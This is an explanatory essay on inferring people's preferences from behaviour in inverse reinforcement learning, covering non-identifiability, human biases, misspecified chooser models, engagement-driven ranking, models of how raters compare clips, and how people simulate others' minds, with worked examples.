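These results also depend on assumptions about the chooser. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert's choices are optimal apart from softmax noise of known size, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If the expert falls short of this, their guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to the shortfall. What an observer can infer also depends on how the person discounts the future. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that for any two different ways of discounting, there is an environment in which two rewards produce identical behaviour under one and different behaviour under the other. An observer who misjudges how Ben discounts may therefore treat two rewards as interchangeable when they are not.

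### When the chooser's rationality is unknown

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that the observer knows how the person decides. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the process, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observation cannot help. The observer must find the right pair (p, R) among all the pairs that produce this behaviour.

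Suppose Ben takes the 14-minute river path every day and never the 10-minute hill road. At least three explanations fit:

- Ben is rational and dislikes the climb as much as 6 extra minutes. The river path is worth −14 and the hill road −16, and he picks the higher number.
- Ben is anti-rational and has the opposite reward. The river path is worth +14 and the hill road +16, and he picks the lower number.
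- Ben has no preferences at all, so his reward is zero everywhere. His planner ignores rewards and simply makes him take the river path.

An assistant that accepted the rational explanation would look for flat, quick routes for Ben, while one that accepted the anti-rational explanation would look for the hilliest and slowest. Observing him in more environments would not show which explanation is right, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves his predicted choices unchanged on any map.

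The softmax formula contains the same ambiguity. Ana's purchases fit a β of 1 and a utility difference of 1.1, but a β of −1 and a difference of −1.1 give the same probabilities. On the second reading, she would rather walk on but tends to pick the option she likes less. Researchers exclude this reading by requiring β to be positive, a sensible assumption that her purchases can't confirm.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the behaviour. They then use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. Whatever an AI system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. Since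 behaviour alone rules out no reward function, the system cannot rule out regret this large.

### Does simplicity help?

Almost any set of data fits infinitely many theories, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler theories doesn't rule out explanations such as Ben being anti-rational, even though nobody would seriously propose them.

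Here, an object's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that produces a correct planner-reward pair can also produce the behaviour with a short addition that runs the planner on the reward. The simplest correct pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the behaviour.

Three odd pairs of planner and reward come close to this minimum, because each needs only a few lines on top of a program for the behaviour. The first combines a zero reward with a planner that ignores it and outputs the behaviour. The second combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. The third reverses both the planner and the reward of the second. The authors call these pairs degenerate because they repeat the behaviour without explaining it. A separate construction reverses both parts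 of the correct pair, whatever it is, by adding only two minus signs.

The proofs of all this assume that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The assumption is needed because someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol and everything else is extremely long. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

The other half of the case is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that the pair people would accept as a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to specify her biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need the size of this bias for every product and person.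 Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people presented with Allais's lotteries disagreed about which answers were rational. Centuries of work on rationality have also not produced a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

The examples in these arguments show that a sensible account of a person is complex, but not that it is more complex than the person's behaviour. Physicists, for comparison, explain events by laws and starting conditions. They could instead propose a single law, "everything on this list happens", and attach a list of all events. That would fit perfectly, but it isn't the simplest theory, because the shortest way to write the list is presumably to give the real laws and starting conditions and generate it from them. The same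 could be true of Ben. If his real preferences and biases are the shortest way to generate his behaviour, every degenerate pair has to contain them in some form and is slightly longer.

This objection seems right, so the conjecture remains open. But it gives little reason to reject the reversed pair, because "pick the largest" is no simpler than "pick the smallest", and a penalty for climbs is no simpler than a bonus for them. Also, the shortest description of a person might be a description of their brain, which need not divide into wants and biases.

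Preference inference also differs from physics in that choosing between theories with identical predictions can have practical consequences. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the paper's authors, describes an imaginary theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, so an engineer could safely use either. But a machine that acts on the wrong account of Ben's preferences may do him serious harm, even if that account predicts exactly the same behaviour as the right one.

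Other measures of simplicity do not clearly do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the zero-reward pair near the minimum. With a technical assumption about what planners can read, the same holds for the other two pairs. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's favours the planner that takes immediate rewards. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest might still pass. A more promising idea is to narrow down the planners by treating biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and it would infer people's goals from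 evolution's, which are different.

### Wanting and believing

People act on their beliefs as well as their desires, so a mistaken belief can look like an unusual desire. Suppose a man walks twenty minutes to a bookshop that turns out to be closed, and the effort takes 2 units off the value of the trip. He may have been 90% sure the shop was open and valued a visit at 5, which makes the trip worth 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. He may have known it was closed and wanted only a walk, which he valued at 4.5, so the trip was again worth 2.5. Or he may have thought there was only a 10% chance it was open, but valued a visit at 45 because he badly wanted a particular book, which also gives 0.1 × 45 − 2 = 2.5. Our estimate of how much he wanted to visit the shop ranges from 0 to 45, depending on what we assume he believed.

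*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. We naturally assume that she underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, but her behaviour also fits a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. If we instead explain it by a strong bias towards immediate pleasures, we may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night, and a machine trying to help her might then delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

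More observation often helps. For example, we can tell the man that the bookshop is closed and see whether he still sets out. But this test assumes that he believes us and plans sensibly based on what we tell him.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds four tens. In this hand, the two goals are exact opposites. To tell which goal she has, in practice we would look at what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining her internal workings. If Alice were a program, her code might show whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

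In the unreviewed paper *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes to read beliefs from an agent's physical state in a similar way. Suppose people get into the walker's brain state by reading the shop's opening hours, so brains in that state usually occur in worlds where the shop is open. On this proposal, the walker then believes it is open. Oesterheld admits that this attributes too much to people. A driver's brain may contain the accident statistics for his region, yet he may feel far safer than they justify because he doesn't use them.

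### What extra assumptions and evidence can settle

People infer preferences every day and often agree with one another, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. To agree this often, people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. These assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, include beliefs about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

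If we assume only that people do better at getting what they want than they would by choosing at random, we can rule out the anti-rational Ben, but we still can't tell which of Ben's choices are mistakes. In the discussion below *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a commenter considers someone who drinks coffee every morning but would prefer not to need it. An AI system might correctly treat the coffee as a mistake. It could also reason that people who try heroin then behave as if they want it, and conclude that not having tried heroin is a mistake. Both inferences allow for human error, and behaviour alone doesn't show that the second is absurd.

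People's judgements about one another could supply some of the missing detail. A system could learn from many examples which actions people regard as mistakes. I expect this to work best where those judgements agree, as they do about heroin. It would be much less reliable for Ana's pastries, since one observer may see weakness of will where another sees a small pleasure she is entitled to.

Asking Ben what he wants doesn't settle the question, because speech is also behaviour, and a complete record of what he would do already includes what he would say. An anti-rational Ben would tell us that he hates hills, because that would lead us to send him along the river. What Ben says becomes evidence once we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want. This is a normative assumption, though one most people would accept. Even with it, people's accounts of their own values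 can change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.

The theorem covers only what a person does, so it doesn't apply to evidence from the brain. Two people, or two programs, can behave identically and work differently inside. If Ben's brain computed the cost of each road and then chose the road with the lower cost, that would count against the anti-rational reading. But it is hard to know what the brain's signals mean. A variable in Alice's program may be named "chance of winning" without the program using it that way, and neurons don't come with names. Researchers would probably have to interpret the signals by comparing them with behaviour whose purpose they already think they know.

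### Learning biases from data

If people plan in the same way across many tasks, a machine might learn how they plan from tasks where their goals are obvious, then use that to infer their goals in other tasks. Shah and colleagues tested this idea with simulated agents whose true rewards they knew. The agents moved around randomly generated maps of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. There were six types of agent. One was optimal, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident about this. The other two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, but only one of them took this bias into account when planning. Each type also had a noisy version, making twelve in all.

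The researchers used a neural network that can imitate many kinds of planning. They assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way on similar maps, and tried two further assumptions. In one method, they learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other, they used no known rewards but assumed that the agent was close to optimal. They first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the data. For comparison, they also kept the planner fixed as either optimal or softmax.

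Each method's score was the true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Each method was also tested on how well it predicted an agent's moves on maps with the walls rearranged.

| Method | Reward collected, average over 12 agents | Moves of the optimal agent predicted on new maps |
|---|---|---|
| Planner fixed as optimal | 67% | 61% |
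| Planner fixed as softmax | 80% | 60% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, near-optimal start | 86% | 64% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no such start | 3% | 72% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed planners on average. Without the near-optimal start (last row), however, the method predicted the optimal agent's moves better than any other method but inferred rewards that were almost useless. This is the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described, in an actual learning system. A developer who judged the five methods only by their predictions would have chosen the one that was worst at inferring rewards.

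The flexible neural network was also less accurate in some cases because it planned only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal agent rose from under 90% to 98%. The exact planner also beat both learning methods on all five biased agents without noise, but it scored below 9% on two of the noisy agents. The maps may have made bias look less harmful than it is, because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where that square is, even if it took a foolish route. Shah and colleagues, who did not test the method on real people, concluded that for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

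Later work suggests that biases can even help an observer infer preferences, if the observer knows what the biases are. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a dangerous hole with two rewards nearby, so her behaviour doesn't show which reward she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she likes more. An observer who wrongly thought the optimist was rational would misread this move, perhaps concluding that she doesn't mind falling in.

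### Returning a set of possible rewards

If behaviour fits many reward functions, an algorithm can return all of them instead of picking one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several people who pursue the same goal imperfectly. Someone first has to set a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The algorithm then keeps every reward function under which each person stays within their limit.

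Suppose Ben and his friend Carla both find a climb as bad as h extra minutes of riding, and assume that neither ever loses more than one minute by choosing badly. Ben takes a flat road of 14 minutes over a hill road of 10, so h must be at least 3. Carla takes a hill road of 10 minutes over a flat road of 20, so h can be at most 11. Their choices therefore place h between 3 and 11, even if neither chooses perfectly. Adding a third cyclist under the same assumptions can narrow this range but not widen it.

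Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough varied demonstrations, the set of possible rewards can shrink to those that would make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to behaving ideally. They also construct cases where two standard methods, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and learning from rankings, keep a fixed error that their own method avoids.

A small limit on mistakes also excludes the anti-rational Ben, who would be making the worst possible choice on every ride, but it cannot exclude the Ben who wants nothing, because someone indifferent loses nothing whatever he chooses. A constant reward therefore always stays in the set, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to avoid selecting it. The limits have to come from outside the data. If Ben actually lost three minutes by choosing the river path, because he misjudges how long it takes,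 his true h is 1, and the algorithm has already discarded that value.

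## What goes wrong when the model of the chooser is wrong?

If Ben always underestimates how long the river path takes, an observer who follows him for a year will see the same mistake every day. In the softmax model, mistakes are random, so they should even out over many choices. But Ben's bias pushes the estimate of his preferences in the same direction every time, so more data makes the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

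Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model of the chooser and how the chooser actually decides. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what they value.

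### Impatience

Suppose a treat is worth +10 to Ana when she eats it and −15 one step later, and going without is worth 0. Without discounting, the treat is worth −5. But Ana discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. When she can eat the treat immediately, it is worth 10 − 15/2 = +2.5 to her, so she eats it. Three steps earlier, it was worth 10/4 − 15/5 = −0.5, and she would have turned it down.

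An observer who assumes Ana is rational and sees her eat the treat will conclude that it is good for her. If she follows the softmax model with β = 1, she eats it 92% of the time, from which the observer infers a value of +2.5. The true total is −5, so the estimate has the wrong sign, and an assistant that relied on it would keep bringing her treats.

Adding an ordinary discount factor to the observer's model doesn't solve this. With a factor of 0.6 per step, the treat is worth 10 − 9 = +1 at the counter. Three steps earlier, both terms are multiplied by the same 0.216, so the treat still looks worth eating. Someone who discounts this way never changes her mind just because the treat is closer, but Ana does. She might order fruit on Monday for Thursday's breakfast, then buy a pastry on Thursday. An observer who records only her choices at the counter will miss this reversal.

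An observer who sees both choices still has to decide which one reflects Ana's real preference. Treating the undiscounted −5 as her real preference gives priority to the choice she makes when planning ahead. That is a normative assumption, which the observer can't infer from behaviour alone.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs and impatience together. In one of their examples, Alice takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. A rational agent who wanted doughnuts would have gone to another branch closer to where Alice started, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking. Alice's behaviour makes sense if she discounts hyperbolically and is naive, meaning that she doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her more once they are close. Beth has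 similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own lapses, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

The program uses Bayes' rule to assign a probability to each of many possible agents, which differ in their utilities for the restaurants, beliefs about which are open, strength of discounting, level of softmax noise, and type (naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all). From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not much more, since she gave in to the doughnuts.

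Assuming that people know the facts causes a different error, because it pushes the estimate of their preferences towards what they ended up with and away from what they were trying to get. Suppose Beth walks to a café, and a noodle shop on her route is closed. An observer who assumes she knew this will conclude that she was heading for the café all along. But she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. The program considers both explanations, so it treats her walk as evidence that she likes noodles if she was fairly sure the shop was open, but not as evidence either way if she thought it was closed.

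In a third example, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and takes the long route to the café once. A model without impatience infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because the detour looks like an effort to avoid temptation. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) also thought the person preferred the café, a split that could easily be due to chance.

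Their other experiments support the program better. In one, 120 people first saw two earlier trips suggesting that the agent preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's path and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another, 71 people saw one of the paths without this history and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs or simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's ratings followed the same pattern.

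These results show that the program's inferences are somewhat like an onlooker's. They can't show that either set of inferences is right, since Alice and Beth are fictional and have no preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies face Ana's problem on a large scale, because their ranking algorithms learn mostly from what people click on, share and reply to. In 2022, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a model of why this can mislead the companies. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. After each post, the impulsive side may carry on to the next one automatically. The deliberate side decides whether to continue only when the impulsive side doesn't carry on.

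Suppose a user's deliberate side wants to leave after the first post, but after each post there is a 90% chance that her impulsive side carries on. She will see 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 posts on average. If the company makes the feed more compelling and raises this chance to 95%, she will see 20. Her engagement has doubled, although she wanted to leave just as much as before. Another user might read five useful posts, find what she came for and close the app. A system that treats time spent as a measure of value would rank this visit well below both of the first user's.

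Smitha Milli and colleagues looked for this gap in an audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. They compared the posts the algorithm picked for a group of users with the most recent posts from accounts those users followed, and asked the users about both. Among political posts, the algorithm's picks more often expressed anger and hostility towards the other political side. Users liked the algorithm's picks slightly more overall, but they did not prefer its political picks.

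Engagement therefore contains some information about what people want, but it seems least reliable for posts that provoke them. The audit's standard was users' stated preferences, which are also imperfect because people may be reluctant to admit that they enjoy an angry post. When the researchers ranked posts by stated preference instead, users saw less anger and hostility, but possibly also more posts that agreed with their views.

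### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She doesn't notice a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In general, an observer who doesn't realize that a person overlooked an option will infer that the person dislikes or doesn't care about whatever is good about it.

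Freedman and colleagues used simulations to measure the harm caused by a wrong model of the chooser. A simulated person chose the best route she could think of across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot inferred her preferences from that route. The researchers compared a robot that knew which routes she had considered with one that was wrong about this. The median loss from being wrong was zero in every condition, but the average loss varied widely between conditions.

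| Was the best route among those the person considered? | Routes the robot thought she considered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some wrongly added | about 0 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some wrongly added | 2.06 |

The losses in the top two rows cancel because each case is the reverse of the other. If a robot loses by wrongly leaving out certain routes, a robot that wrongly includes them in the reverse case gains the same amount. When both cases are equally likely and the person would choose the same route in either, the expected loss is zero.

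The bottom row includes a single loss of 24.7. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes in mind and chose the least bad one, which was the worst of the routes the robot thought she had considered. The robot concluded that she wanted a long walk through as much lava as possible, the opposite of what she wanted.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming that people considered many options, since this makes the bottom row less likely. This advice can fail, as in the peanut example, where the robot assumed too many options and still got the shopper's preferences backwards. Asking her whether she had seen the other packet would have helped more. The simulations also mostly used randomly chosen sets of routes, whereas real shoppers overlook things for reasons such as dull packaging.

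### Information missing from the record

The observer may also know less than the person did. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who always give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, an observer using standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly 25% of the time.

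Because the doctors choose B 75% of the time, they seem to prefer it mildly for every patient, by the same 1.1 units as Ana prefers the pastry. In fact, they strongly prefer A for some patients and B for others. An observer who lacks the information they used will therefore underestimate how strong their preferences are and how carefully they choose. Ana's 1.1 units could likewise be the average of a strong desire for the pastry on fifteen mornings and a strong aversion to it on the five when she felt ill.

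Benac and colleagues developed a method that estimates how much information might be missing from the recorded data. It first runs ordinary IRL on the data and keeps the resulting reward function fixed. It then finds the smallest adjustment to the rewards in each episode that would make the person's actions look close to optimal. The larger the adjustments, the more information may be missing.

In simulated navigation tasks, the adjustments averaged 1.2 when one hidden fact determined the route and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden facts. In a cancer treatment simulator, they grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's data. In real intensive care records of how clinicians treated low blood pressure, ordinary IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' decisions when it used all the recorded variables. The adjustments raised this to 89% and averaged 5.6. When the method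 was given only the time, the adjustments had to be more than twice as large. Adding a few variables that barely predicted the decisions made almost no difference, so the measure seems to respond to relevant information and not just to the number of variables.

The method can't recover the missing facts, and it assumes that the decision-makers are experts. If a tired doctor prescribes the wrong drug, the method will attribute her mistake to information that the hospital failed to record. Assuming expertise may be reasonable for intensive care, but it would be a poor assumption for Ana's breakfasts, because we want to find out whether she is making a mistake.

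### People who are still learning what they like

Someone who has just joined a film service may watch two films in each of five genres before settling on thrillers and watching twenty more. If we count all her choices equally, we will underestimate how much she likes thrillers, because her first ten choices were experiments. We will also conclude that she likes the other four genres equally, although she may have enjoyed the comedies and hated the horror films.

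Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning. They first assume only that the learner's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then identify her favourite simply by assuming that her latest choice was the best one. The total loss from following this rule exceeds the learner's own by at most a fixed amount.

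But no method can reliably infer how much she likes everything else. The proof uses a learner who always picks the same option. She might value it far above the rest, or value all the options equally and have no reason to switch. She behaves the same way in both cases, however long we watch.

The observer can learn more if the learner follows a softmax model and her estimates of the options gradually become accurate. The observer can then estimate each option's reward from the share of times she has chosen it, as we did with Ana's odds. If the learner improves at a typical rate, the observer's average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes about four times as many choices. The guarantee is weaker when she rarely picks some of the options.

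It also depends on her continuing to choose worse options at a steady rate after she knows they are worse. The film fan who now watches only thrillers doesn't do this, so the useful evidence about comedy and horror is in her early choices, and perhaps in which films she switched off halfway. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model doesn't use such evidence, and their results are theorems, not tests on people.

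### What raters compare

An observer who collects people's comparisons instead of watching them act still needs a model of how they choose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually assume that a rater shown two clips of behaviour prefers the one with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people instead judge how good the decisions in each clip were.

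The paper illustrates this with two clips of a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and ends up about to crash. In the second, it starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash costs 50 points and a scrape costs 1. The first clip ends before the crash, so it totals 0, while the second totals −1. If raters go by totals and β = 1, 73% of them should prefer the first clip.

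Knox and colleagues' alternative uses regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the value of a state, as before. The first car starts at 0 and ends at −50, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second starts at −1, since a scrape is the best it can hope for, and ends at 0. Its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. On this model, almost everyone should prefer the second clip.

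The researchers tested both models on 1,812 comparisons that 50 people made between clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The participants had learned what each event was worth in dollars, so the true rewards were known, which is rare in this field. The regret model predicted their answers slightly better, giving the answers they chose a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the total-reward model and 50% for guessing. Both models led to nearly optimal driving when there was a lot of data, but the regret model did so more often when there was little.

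Assuming the wrong model of how raters choose can cause serious problems in some tasks. Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. Raters who compare total points for clips of equal length would give the same answers if the van gained 1 point per step, because adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally. But a van that gains points by driving will avoid arriving. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a 2023 follow-up, examines the case where raters judge by regret but developers assume they compare totals. The numbers the developers treat as rewards actually measure how each move compares with the best one available.

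### How far small errors spread

All models of people are at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that the standard models don't guarantee this. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the chooser's discount factor, or about where actions lead, the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one.

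Potential shaping, which we met in the example of Ben's riverside park, helps explain this. Suppose the observer thinks Ben's discount factor is 0.99 per step. She could infer that he gets a reward of 990 for entering the park and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. With her discount factor, these cancel (990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0), so this reward function fits Ben's behaviour as well as one that ignores the park. But if his real discount factor is 0.98, they add up to 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = +10. A machine that pursued this reward function with the correct discount factor would go out of its way to take Ben through the park. Larger numbers would make the error as large as we like.

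Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in observed behaviour can correspond to completely different rewards. For example, if Ben takes the river path on 51% of days, he slightly prefers it, and if he takes it on 49%, he slightly prefers the hill. Their measure of error ignores the overall strength of preferences, so these two cases count as opposites. In practice, Ben would lose very little if an assistant confused them. The discounting result is more worrying because the losses can be large.

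A wrong β multiplies all of a person's estimated preference strengths by the same number, so their order and relative sizes don't change. The error matters only if we compare her preference strengths with someone else's.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They agree that someone could construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, and they report support from simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include a single best-fitting reward, which real problems rarely have, and a technical requirement that nobody has shown to be typical.

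The disagreement is largely about which rewards an observer should consider. If the only unknown is how much Ben dislikes the climb, small errors have little effect on our estimate. For example, if he had taken the river path on 75% of days instead of 80%, our estimate of his dislike would have fallen only from 5.4 minutes to 5.1. The reward of 990 for entering a park is possible only if every place in town can have its own reward. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their results, but the true reward then has to be among those that remain. Google's model, which has a separate reward for every road connection, has much more room for this kind of error than a model with two features.

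### Knowing the bias

A bias does less damage if the observer knows about it. A known bias can even reveal preferences that a rational person's behaviour would hide, as we saw with the optimist who heads for the reward she likes more. *Human irrationality* also compares observers who know a simulated person's bias with observers who assume softmax choice. Wrongly assuming softmax reduced accuracy by far more than accuracy varied from one known bias to another.

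One of the simulated people looks only a few steps ahead. She walks to a small nearby reward because she can't see a much larger one further away. A softmax observer thinks she saw both and concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the distant one. An observer who knows how far ahead she looks would draw no conclusion about the distant reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to get closer to this kind of knowledge. Researchers can add biases to the model by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or try to learn them from data, as Shah and colleagues did with simulated planners. Adding them by hand works only for biases that someone has thought of. Impatience is a familiar bias, but published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely. Skalse and Abate also leave open whether their result about discount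 factors extends to hyperbolic discounting.

A developer can at least check how much an estimate depends on the assumed bias by repeating the inference with several plausible values. For Ana's treat, the estimate is +2.5 or −5, depending on whether the model includes her impatience. Recording more purchases at the counter wouldn't show which is right, but seeing what she orders three days ahead might.

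## How well do people judge others' preferences by imagining their position?

Ben's rides home are consistent with his hating flat roads and always picking the option he likes least. Nobody who knows him takes this idea seriously, partly because they can imagine being on his bike at the foot of a hill after a day's work. Imagining his position lets them assume things his behaviour can't show, such as that he wants roughly what most people would want there. But these assumptions come from the mind of the person imagining, as do many of the errors people make in judging what others prefer.

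Suppose Ana is running late and asks Ben to choose her breakfast. He imagines her morning, with a long meeting ahead and nothing eaten since the night before, and thinks he would want something hot and filling in her place. Then he adjusts his choice because he knows she eats less than he does and is trying to cut down on sugar. He could go wrong at any step, by picturing her morning wrongly, misjudging his own reaction or adjusting by the wrong amount.

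### Simulating a mind or applying a theory

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman argued in the 1980s that people understand each other largely by simulation. In Goldman's version, Ben pretends to have Ana's beliefs and desires, uses his own decision-making system to reach a decision, and attributes that decision to her instead of acting on it. He doesn't need to know how people make decisions, just as an engineer can test a model plane in a wind tunnel without being able to calculate the airflow. Gordon thought that Ben can imagine being Ana, rather than imagining himself in her place, so he doesn't have to examine his own reaction and transfer it to her. If Ben hates raisins and Ana loves them, imagining himself in her place could lead him to predict wrongly that she'll refuse them, a mistake he would avoid by imagining being her.

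The rival view is that people apply a theory of minds, general knowledge they start building in childhood. Ben may know that people who skipped dinner usually want a large breakfast, and he could use this rule even if he had never felt hungry.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols defended the theory view by pointing to cases where people fail to predict what they would do. In an experiment by Ellen Langer, office workers who had picked their own one-dollar lottery ticket asked an average of $8.67 for it, while those who had been handed a ticket asked an average of $1.96. Most people who hear about this result are surprised. Stich and Nichols argued that if people made predictions by running their own decision-making system, it should have produced the same behaviour. Simulationists reply that even a good system makes wrong predictions from wrong inputs, and that imagining a ticket may differ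 too much from holding one.

Most researchers now think people use both simulation and theories about others. *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021) describes people as drawing on others' behaviour, stored knowledge (including stereotypes) and their own reactions, with no consensus on when they use each. The mixture affects accuracy because simulation tends to pull an estimate towards the predictor's own tastes, while a theory pulls it towards the predictor's beliefs about people like the one being judged.

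### Starting from oneself

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) propose in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people estimate another person's view by starting from their own and adjusting it in small steps. After each step, they check whether the new estimate is plausible for the other person, and they stop at the first one that is.

Suppose Ben likes his curry at 8 on a ten-point scale of heat and is ordering for Ana, who likes hers milder. He thinks her preference could be anywhere from 3 to 6. He starts at 8, rejects 7 as too hot for her, and stops at 6, although the middle of his range is 4.5. A friend who knows just as much about Ana but likes her own curry at 1 would work upwards and stop at 3. The theory therefore predicts that people will usually adjust too little, and even less when they are rushed or not trying hard.

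To test the effect of effort, Epley and colleagues gave 61 students a cup of Coke and a cup of Pepsi and told them which was which. Most thought they could taste the difference. The students then estimated how many people could identify the two drinks without being told. In a separate group, 50% identified them correctly, no better than guessing. Students offered no prize estimated 65%, while those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the best estimate said 54%. Since the prize gave them no new information about other people, they must have made better use of what they already knew.

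Another of the experiments suggests that adjustment doesn't always stop too early. Students who knew what a speaker thought of a comedy show judged whether an uninformed listener would hear his message as sarcastic. With three seconds to answer, they expected the listener to hear sarcasm in 66% of messages when they knew the speaker had disliked the show and in 28% when he had liked it. When they took their time, the figures were 50% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

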